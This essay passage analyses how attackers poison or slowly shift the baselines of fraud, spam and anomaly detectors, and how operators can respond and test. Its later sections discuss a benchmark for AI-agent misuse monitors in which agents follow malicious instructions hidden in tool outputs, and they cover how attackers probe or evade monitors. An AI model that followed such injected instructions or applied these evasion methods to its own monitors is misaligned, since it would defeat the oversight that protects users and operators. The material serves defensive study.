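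Korycki and Krawczyk propose a robust detector that is a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Like the autoencoder in MalProtect, it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, but it also reconstructs the labels. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 inputs and follows its trend. It reports drift if the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next.

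Two additions protect the network from learning the attacker's data. One limits the influence of inputs that differ greatly from the rest of their class. The other is a noise model that switches off parts of the input that look corrupted. When the researchers tested the additions separately, limiting extreme inputs helped more against instance-based poisoning, and the noise model helped more against concept-based poisoning. Without either, the detector was only slightly better than standard ones.

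The main experiments compared the robust detector with five standard ones, each paired with the same type of classifier, on six artificial and six real data streams of between one million and 9.6 million inputs each. Instance-based poisoning gave between 5% and 25% of the inputs a wrong label. All the detectors performed acceptably at 5% and 10%, but at higher levels the classifiers that relied on standard detectors were often little more accurate than guessing. With the robust detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even at 25%.

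Concept-based poisoning did more damage with far less data. The largest attack added 100 false concepts of 250 inputs each. These 25,000 inputs made up at most 2.5% of a stream. Given enough false concepts, the classifier did worse than random guessing with all five standard detectors. Such a small share of inputs can't lower accuracy that much by itself, so most of the damage must have come from the classifier adapting to them. The robust detector again did best on every stream, and it still did best when only 5% to 30% of the inputs had labels.

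These results show that the classifier stayed accurate, but the study doesn't count how many real drifts the detector found or how many false ones it ignored. The study's summary score is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it as the share of performance lost to poisoning yet treats higher values as better.

The researchers didn't tailor the attacks to the detector either. They flipped labels at random and generated the false concepts with standard software. They assume that poisoned inputs are a small part of the stream and may come and go, while real drift becomes increasingly common. An attacker who knew this could sustain a false concept and increase its share of the stream, imitating real drift. At some point, the false concept is a new kind of traffic, and the operator may be right to adapt to it.

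### Moving the baseline a little at a time

A sudden change in the data may alert someone, so an attacker may prefer to shift the baseline slowly. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

Suppose a card processor compares each day's payments to a group of merchants with the average of the previous 30 days, and raises an alarm if the total is 20% higher. Legitimate traffic is steady, but an attacker adds just enough fraudulent payments to make the total grow by 1% a day. The total never exceeds the 30-day average by more than about 16%, so after 70 days it has doubled without an alarm, and half of the payments are fraudulent. A monitor with a fixed reference would have raised an alarm on day 19, but it would also have raised one for merchants whose legitimate business was growing.

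An attacker can also widen the baseline. Suppose the daily number of payments averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and the alarm goes off three standard deviations above the average, at 1,150. If the attacker adds 200 payments every other day, the average rises to 1,100 and the standard deviation to about 112. The alarm then goes off only at about 1,435, which leaves room for a much larger burst. The attacker has to build up to this in steps, because 200 extra payments would have exceeded the original limit.

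In *Antidote*, an early study of this problem in computer networks, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways to poison a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) and developed a defence. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. A detector can treat those directions as normal and raise an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can therefore send erratic extra traffic along it beforehand, so that large swings on that route become part of the normal pattern.

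One remedy is to estimate the normal pattern with robust statistics, which give extreme values little influence. This helps while most of the data are clean, but much less in the example above, where the attacker is active on half of all days and that activity no longer looks extreme.

Slow poisoning works better against some systems than others. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) argues that certain neural-network detectors for industrial control systems are robust to it even though they keep training on new data. The readings in such a system physically depend on one another, so an attacker has less room to falsify them gradually than with a stream of payments.

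### Teaching a bank to accept fraud

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a poisoning attack on bank transfers. The attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers of an Italian bank and can see their past transfers and send money in their name. The attack runs for two months, and the bank retrains its fraud model every week or every two weeks.

The attacker first trains a substitute for the bank's model, then invents transfers with amounts and times that suit each victim. If the substitute rejects a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, and sends the bank only transfers that the substitute accepts. When the bank accepts a fraudulent transfer, that transfer enters the next training set as genuine, much as a missed jailbreak enters as benign when a detector trains on its own labels. The attacker then tries larger amounts. When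 the bank detects a fraud, it protects that victim for the rest of the simulation.

The researchers tested three levels of attacker knowledge. With no knowledge of the bank's model, the attacker trained the substitute on older transfers from the same bank. With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew the model's features and retraining schedule, but this extra knowledge brought no consistent benefit. With full knowledge, the substitute was an exact copy of the bank's model, so the bank never detected anything. The largest theft in that case was €1,029,231.

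The attacks were profitable even when the attacker lacked full knowledge. The bank eventually detected fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often too late. The attacker stole between €42,000 and €388,000, and the weekly takings grew by about 20% to 130% a week on average.

The countermeasure is to train the model on imitation attacks. The bank takes genuine transfers, keeps the amount and time, and changes details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the customer's internet address. It labels the altered transfers that fool its current model as fraud, adds them to the training data, and retrains the model. The table shows the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, for six fraud models retrained every two weeks.

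| Fraud model | No knowledge | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

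Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, did best with the countermeasure. The random forest with an autoencoder gained little, and in one test the attacker stole 32% more with the countermeasure. Most of the benefit came from stopping the first fraud against each victim. Once a fraud had got through, the model still had trouble with later ones.

The countermeasure also raised the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. That is a considerable drawback, since the models already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers. Filtering suspicious data out of the training set did not reliably help, because the frauds looked like ordinary transfers.

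Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that fraudsters can poison a production model, arguing that such systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters could hardly add enough to affect the training. In the Italian simulation, an attacker without full knowledge indeed got only about 55 to 114 transfers accepted per run, out of some 476,000 in the dataset.

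But many of the model's features describe the customer's own history, such as how much the customer has sent to the same account in the past 30 days. The average customer in the data made only about eight transfers in five months, so two to four accepted frauds can change a victim's record substantially. The attacker may have distorted the histories of 30 customers more than the model's general criteria for fraud. Paladini and colleagues did not test a bank that never retrained, so their results can't separate the two effects. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, but against the neural network it let an attacker with full knowledge steal up to €914,000, almost twice as much.

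The simulation probably overstates what a real attacker could steal. It assumes that no victim complains about missing money during the two months. Most of the fraud in the bank's training data was artificial, and the attacker's training data came from the same bank.

### False reports from users

The attacker in the Italian simulation could not choose the labels, but on many platforms users supply them. An email provider may learn from people who mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder. A spammer can open accounts on the same service, send spam to them and mark it as "not spam".

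Suppose a spam campaign reaches 10,000 people and 100 of them (1%) report it. If the spammer controls 200 mailboxes and marks the message as legitimate in each, a system that weights all reports equally will count twice as many "legitimate" reports as spam reports. The spammer needs few accounts because most honest users never report anything.

The provider can give less weight to accounts without a reliable record. If each of the spammer's new accounts counts as a tenth of an established one, the 200 false reports count as only 20. A patient spammer can build a record by correctly reporting other people's spam for a few months. Checking a random sample of messages is harder to manipulate because the spammer can't choose which messages the reviewers see. But it costs more, and a small sample may miss a new campaign.

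An attacker can also fake a break by filing false reports. If hundreds of accounts report a shop's newsletter as spam on the same day, the filter's measured error rate jumps. An operator who retrains the filter on those reports may then block legitimate mail. In payments, false disputes have a similar effect, though each one requires a real purchase and a customer willing to lie about it.

### How large a change can contamination hide?

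Li and Yu calculate how much an attacker can hide by controlling a given share of the data. In their model, each observation comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the attacker with probability ε. The attacker may choose a different distribution at every step. The clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ, and their mean changes by κ. In a long record, no method can reliably locate the change for all such data if

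κ < 2σ√ε.

With 1% contamination, √ε is 0.1, so an attacker can hide a change of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the streams before and after the change can be exactly the same.

For example, suppose that out of every 99 clean observations, 98 are 0 and one is −10. After the change, the rare value is +10 instead, which raises the clean mean by 0.2, or 0.2 standard deviations. An attacker who adds one observation to every 99 can send +10 before the change and −10 after it. In both periods, every 100 observations contain 98 zeros, one +10 and one −10. If they arrive in random order, no detector can find the change. Without the attacker, the first +10 would have revealed it.

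The example depends on rare, extreme clean values that the monitor can't distinguish from the attacker's. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* that a live monitor can detect smaller changes when clean data seldom contain extreme values. For normally distributed data, the smallest detectable change is of order ε√log(1/ε) instead of √ε. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.02 standard deviations at 1% contamination, a tenth of the limit in the example. Payment amounts contain many extreme values, so an operator may do better monitoring their logarithms or the fraud scores, which have a fixed range.

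Reaching 1% is easier when the monitored stream is small. An attacker would need 10,000 payments a day at a processor that handles a million, but only five at a shop that handles 500. Monitoring each merchant separately makes a small attack easier to see, but it also lets an attacker corrupt the baseline with fewer payments.

The model spreads contamination evenly over time, but a real attacker may be able to concentrate it, which Li and Yu point out would do more damage. An attacker who controls 1% of a 10,000-observation record could place all 100 observations next to a change and shift its apparent position by 100 steps.

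Contamination is much less useful for hiding a jump. Tang and colleagues find that for very large changes, the detection delay is of order log(Δ/α)/log(1/ε), where Δ is the number of observations before the change, α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm, and ε is the contamination rate. One extreme value might be contamination, but several in a row are unlikely to be. If the change comes after 10,000 observations and both α and ε are 1%, the formula gives a delay of three observations. If ε is 10%, it gives six.

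## How should a monitor respond, and how should it be tested?

Once a jump sets off an alarm, the operator has to stop the attack, but any response the attacker can see helps them plan the next one. Responding later or less openly reveals less, but the attack may then do more harm, and innocent users may face restrictions they can't see or contest.

### The cycle of attack and defence

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), described how Facebook defended itself against phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divided the contest into four phases:

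1. **Attack.** The attack is under way, and the defender hasn't noticed it.
2. **Detect.** The defender has noticed it and is preparing a response.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response.

The attack makes money in the first two phases, which correspond to the detection delay and the response lag. A defender can shorten those phases or lengthen the other two. If the first two phases last 52 hours, as in the invented fraud example, and the last two also last 52 hours, the attack makes money half of the time. Halving the first two phases would reduce this to a third, and tripling the last two would reduce it to a quarter.

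Facebook lengthened the third phase by hiding its responses, and the fourth by relying on features that are hard to change. In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook filtered by text. The phishers then added punctuation, HTML tags and images, which took almost no effort. When Facebook also began to use IP addresses and users' spam reports, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers to continue.

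### What each response reveals

The table compares four common responses.

| Response | What the attacker learns | Harm in the meantime | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate block | Which input failed, at once | None from blocked inputs | A failed payment or message |
| Delayed or grouped ban | That something failed, but not which input | Everything sent before the ban, unless the operator can undo it | A lost account and little idea why |
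| Silent limit | Nothing, until the attacker checks the results | Little, if the limit works | A restriction they can't see or appeal |
| Extra verification | That the operator is suspicious, and how the check works | Whatever passes the check | Delay, annoyance and sometimes loss of privacy |

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) compared immediate and delayed responses in an experiment on Instagram. It studied services that log in to their customers' accounts and automatically follow other people or like their posts, mostly to attract attention in return. The researchers set a daily limit on these actions and divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked follows above the limit. In another, it removed them a day later. A control group had no restrictions.

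The services reacted to the blocks at once by cutting their activity to just below the limit, and then kept testing it. They didn't react to the delayed removals, either during the six-week experiment or when the researchers later extended the removals to 90% of accounts for a week. Both responses eventually removed the same excess follows. When Instagram kept blocking likes for several more months, all the services moved their likes to other networks, where the block didn't apply.

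These services had little reason to check whether the follows lasted, since their customers bore the loss. But a fraudster waiting for stolen goods will notice if they don't arrive. Delay also works best when the operator can undo the harm. Instagram can remove a follow, but a shop can't easily recover a phone it has shipped. If an attack earns $1,000 an hour, waiting a day costs $24,000. A processor that suspects the merchant can sometimes avoid this loss by accepting the payments and holding back the merchant's payout.

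Delaying answers slows an attacker's learning less if the attacker has many accounts. In the earlier example, a fraudster needed ten probes to find a payment limit below $1,024, each chosen after seeing the previous answer. If the operator answers only once a day, this takes ten days. But a fraudster with enough accounts could send 31 evenly spaced payments on the first day, which narrows the limit to a $32 range. Another 31 on the second day would find it to within a dollar. The fraudster would use 52 more probes but finish in two days instead of ten.

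Silent limits can hide the response for longer. At Facebook, messages from a suspected phishing account remained visible to the account's user but to nobody else. This is a form of shadowbanning, which platforms use when they expect people to evade open sanctions, according to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023). An attacker can discover the limit by messaging a second account and checking whether the message arrives. An innocent user may never think to check, and can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about.

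OpenAI has made some of its restrictions more visible. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. At that point, only a test version of its command-line program notified users, though other programs were due to follow within days. For some GPT-5.6 models, users see a message when a request needs additional safety checks, and OpenAI says this control won't silently switch models. After many risky requests, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the account sends. This makes it harder to work out which request triggered them, but it also slows a legitimate security researcher's unrelated work.

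Stricter responses can affect people who did nothing suspicious. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that uses certain models through the company's API can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole business may lose access. The business can appeal before the seven-day period ends.

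Extra verification is a compromise between blocking and allowing, but attackers can learn to pass it. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that chooses among responses such as a warning, a puzzle, a text-message code and a temporary ban. For each account, the system predicts how much abuse each response would prevent and how much it would harm a legitimate user. It also tries responses whose effects are uncertain, to keep learning.

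In a randomised trial on Instagram in 2023, this system reduced scraping, the automated collection of users' data, by 59% compared with a simple rule that either disabled an account or did nothing. Legitimate activity didn't fall. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5%. The trials counted only scraping that Meta's labelling rules recognised, so they may have missed scrapers who changed their methods.

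Wilson and colleagues also tested a new warning that suspected scrapers had to acknowledge before continuing. Adding it reduced scraping by 15%, and the system selected it 13% of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4%, because some scrapers had learned to get past the warning and resumed almost immediately. A system that measures the effects of its responses can at least detect when one stops working.

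Identity checks are harder to pass repeatedly, but legitimate users must give up some privacy. *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that OpenAI's monitors may affect people doing legitimate security work, who can apply for fuller access. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to create fraudulent accounts. Bans alone had achieved little against the resellers' networks, which replaced each banned account.

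### Responding before the cause is known

An operator who waits to learn the cause of an alarm gives a real attacker more time. One who assumes an attack may block thousands of honest customers. A staged response lets the operator limit the damage while collecting evidence:

1. Apply temporary limits that make sense whether the break is natural or engineered.
2. Label a random sample of the new traffic.
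3. Search earlier traffic for probing.
4. Keep suspicious data out of retraining.
5. Decide on a lasting response, and release or discard the held data.

Suppose a card processor normally handles 1,000 payments an hour for a group of electronics shops. One Friday evening, volume jumps to 3,000 an hour, with most payments about $80, and the change detector raises an alarm. One shop has announced a sale, but nobody knows whether it explains the whole surge. Before investigating, the operator puts the chance of an attack at 9%, the share of engineered breaks in the earlier example.

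The processor could block all these payments or ask customers to confirm them in their banking app. We assume that in an attack all 2,000 extra payments are fraudulent, and that asking for confirmation stops 80% of them. Blocking an honest payment costs $8 in lost business, and each confirmation request costs $1 in annoyance and abandoned purchases.

| Response | Expected fraud prevented per hour | Expected cost to honest customers per hour |
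|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | $11,520 | $2,820 |
| Blocking | $14,400 | $22,560 |

Asking customers to confirm payments is worthwhile even though an attack is unlikely, but blocking the payments isn't. The processor can also let customers confirm payments that the classifier would otherwise decline, which helps if the sale is genuine. Similarly, a content filter could slow the forwarding of a suddenly popular message without deleting it.

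*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a real case that followed a similar order, in which organised groups abused a platform's promotions. At the peak in October and November, a detector that was not yet in service would have flagged thousands of passengers a day. The number began to fall in late November, when staff paused certain promotions. In December they gradually resumed the promotions and, on the 19th, put the detector into service. It found at most about 300 remaining abusers a day, and the attack never regained its earlier size. Other new rules were running at the same time, so it's unclear how much the detector contributed.

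In the electronics example, investigators now call the cardholders behind 300 payments, chosen at random regardless of fraud score. At ten minutes a call, ten investigators finish in five hours. If they found no fraud, the operator could be 95% confident that fraud made up less than 1% of the surge. Instead they find 12 frauds, or 4%, when ordinary traffic would produce fewer than one. The sale therefore explains most of the surge, but someone is using it as cover for roughly 120 fraudulent payments an hour.

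The operator also needs to know whether the confirmations are working. Facebook's system could suppress a response for a small random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The processor could similarly exempt 5% of payments from confirmation, though this would let a few more frauds through.

Next, the operator searches the previous month's records for test payments. Nine of the 12 stolen cards had made a payment under $2 to the same online charity, compared with two of the other 288 cards. Other cards with the same small payment may be used for fraud next, so the operator can protect them now. The operator should run the same search on a group of shops without a surge, because a long enough search will find some coincidence in any data. Finding no test payments doesn't rule out an attack, because the fraudster may have tested the cards elsewhere.

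This search works only if the operator has kept suitable records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what applications built on language models should log for later investigation, including counts of invisible characters, which can hide a forbidden word from a filter, and measures of how far a prompt's meaning is from ordinary use. The paper also warns that attackers may tamper with monitoring data. Logging users' messages reduces their privacy, and a provider that has agreed not to store some customers' requests has less to search.

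Meanwhile, the operator should keep the surge out of the classifier's training data and the monitor's baseline. Otherwise, accepted frauds could enter the next training set as genuine payments, as they did in the simulated attack on the Italian bank. This quarantine should start at the first known test purchase, which may be weeks before the alarm. It should cover only the affected shops and related cards, so that an attacker can't fake a break to stop all retraining and keep other gaps open. The operator can also train one trial model with the quarantined data and one without, then check which payments they score differently.

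The operator's final decision is to relax the classifier for payments that fit the sale and keep requiring confirmation for cards linked to the charity purchases. As labels arrive, the operator adds both genuine and fraudulent payments to the training data, labelled as such. The operator shouldn't wait for a perfect rule. Stein and colleagues preferred responding today, with a 2% false-positive rate and 1,000 users affected by an attack, to responding tomorrow, with a 1% rate and 100,000 affected.

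### A test against informed attackers

A convincing test of this process needs attackers who plan around it. The tester can start with a long recording of real traffic, insert simulated campaigns at random times, and run the classifier, monitor and response procedure on the result. Some campaigns should begin during ordinary weeks and others during sales or holidays. The campaigns should include jumps, slow ramps, probing and attempts to poison the baseline.

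The recording should also contain real natural breaks, such as sales, news events and software updates, as controls. Artificial breaks may be too easy, because a designer who invents a "natural" surge tends to leave out the coincidences that make real ones confusing. The operator should fix all thresholds before the test. DeKoven and colleagues did this on Instagram so that the services couldn't influence the false-positive rate during the experiment.

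Separate teams should then attack the same system at three levels of knowledge, with equal budgets for accounts and probes:

- **None.** The attackers see only what any user sees.
- **The method.** They also know how the monitor works, for example that it runs CUSUM on hourly scores.
- **The full settings.** They also know the features, thresholds, window lengths and retraining schedule, but not random keys that the operator can replace at once.

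The attackers in a test must be able to see the system's responses and adapt, because a fixed set of attacks can't show what attackers learn when the monitor blocks something. The main results are the harm done before containment, including during the response lag, and how many accounts, cards and probes the attacker used. The table gives an invented example.

| Attackers know | Harm before containment | Attacker's cost |
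|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| The method | $35,000 | $18,000 |
| The full settings | $150,000 | $12,000 |

This monitor still gives some protection after its method becomes public, but it depends heavily on keeping its settings secret. Reporting only the top row would make it look much safer than it is.

The tester should also report the average time between false alarms and how often the operator mistook a natural break for an attack. Estimating either precisely takes a lot of data. If false alarms occur at random and a monitor raises none in a year, the tester can be 95% confident only that they are at least four months apart on average. If the operator misjudges two of 20 natural breaks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Real traffic also contains attacks that nobody has found, so investigators need to check supposed false alarms before counting them.

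Offline tests that use recorded customer data can't show how customers would react to a new confirmation screen, and simulated attackers may be less inventive than real ones. A live trial with a control group, like those at Instagram, can measure how real customers and attackers react. But it can't easily include attackers who know the monitor's full settings, so operators need both offline tests and live trials.

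### How current tests compare

Existing studies meet parts of this standard. The Italian banking simulation used three levels of attacker knowledge and reported the money stolen, but had no natural breaks as controls. Chen and colleagues counted the accounts an attacker would lose. The Instagram and Facebook trials involved real attackers and innocent users, but didn't estimate what an attacker with inside knowledge could do.

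*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) proposed a common test for monitors of AI agents. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and software tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns text with a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent follows. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

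Its main advance is to measure timing. Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window, and it may flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. One monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 96% of the split-request attacks, but only 17% within the window. The best monitor flagged 50% within the window. Most of the flags outside the window came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

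Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what it triggers. Cutting off a user before any harmful step is hard to justify, but an early flag could reasonably trigger extra verification. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags up to four messages early, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

The benchmark meets only part of the standard for detecting engineered breaks. The harm window roughly shows whether a monitor acts in time, but not how much harm occurs. The test treats each transcript separately, so it can't measure how long a monitor runs before a false alarm or whether the monitor detects a campaign spread over many accounts. At the permitted false-positive rate of 10%, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get up to 10,000 false flags. Pramod and colleagues also chose the timing thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. Setting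 the thresholds in advance lowered one model's scores on split requests by about 12 points on average.

A single language model wrote the agents' replies and most of the tool outputs, and the main attacks don't change when a monitor catches them. The paper includes an exploratory study of adversarial pressure, but it states that good performance on the benchmark "does not say anything about the robustness to an intentional adversary." Researchers could extend the benchmark by placing the transcripts in recorded traffic from many users and letting attackers rewrite whatever the monitor flags.

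### Should the monitor be secret?

Testers can give attackers the monitor's full settings without publishing them. Keeping the settings secret forces real attackers to use up time and accounts to learn them. DeKoven and colleagues argue that delayed responses greatly increase the time a service needs to work out how Instagram detects it. They also found that publicly available code for one of the services already recognised blocks. Attackers share such tools, so a published threshold would soon help people who couldn't have found it themselves.

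But designers are poor judges of their own defences. Blacklight withstood its designers' adaptive attacks but not a later one by outside researchers, who could study its method because it was public. Outsiders can't check a secret monitor this way, so customers and regulators have to rely on the operator's figures. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. OpenAI asks customers who think it has wrongly blocked them to send the exact message they received, which they couldn't do if the block were silent.

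Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. This works because a leaked key is easy to replace. Blacklight's secret number is also easy to replace, but the hidden features in Predict-Detect are much harder to replace because a processor has a limited number of useful facts about a payment. An operator can therefore publish the general method and keep thresholds and keys private, but should be wary of a design that fails permanently once someone leaks the list of features.

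Outside testers could receive the full settings under a confidentiality agreement and publish the harm, attacker cost and false-alarm time they measured. Other researchers still couldn't repeat the test, and testers whom the operator chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient.
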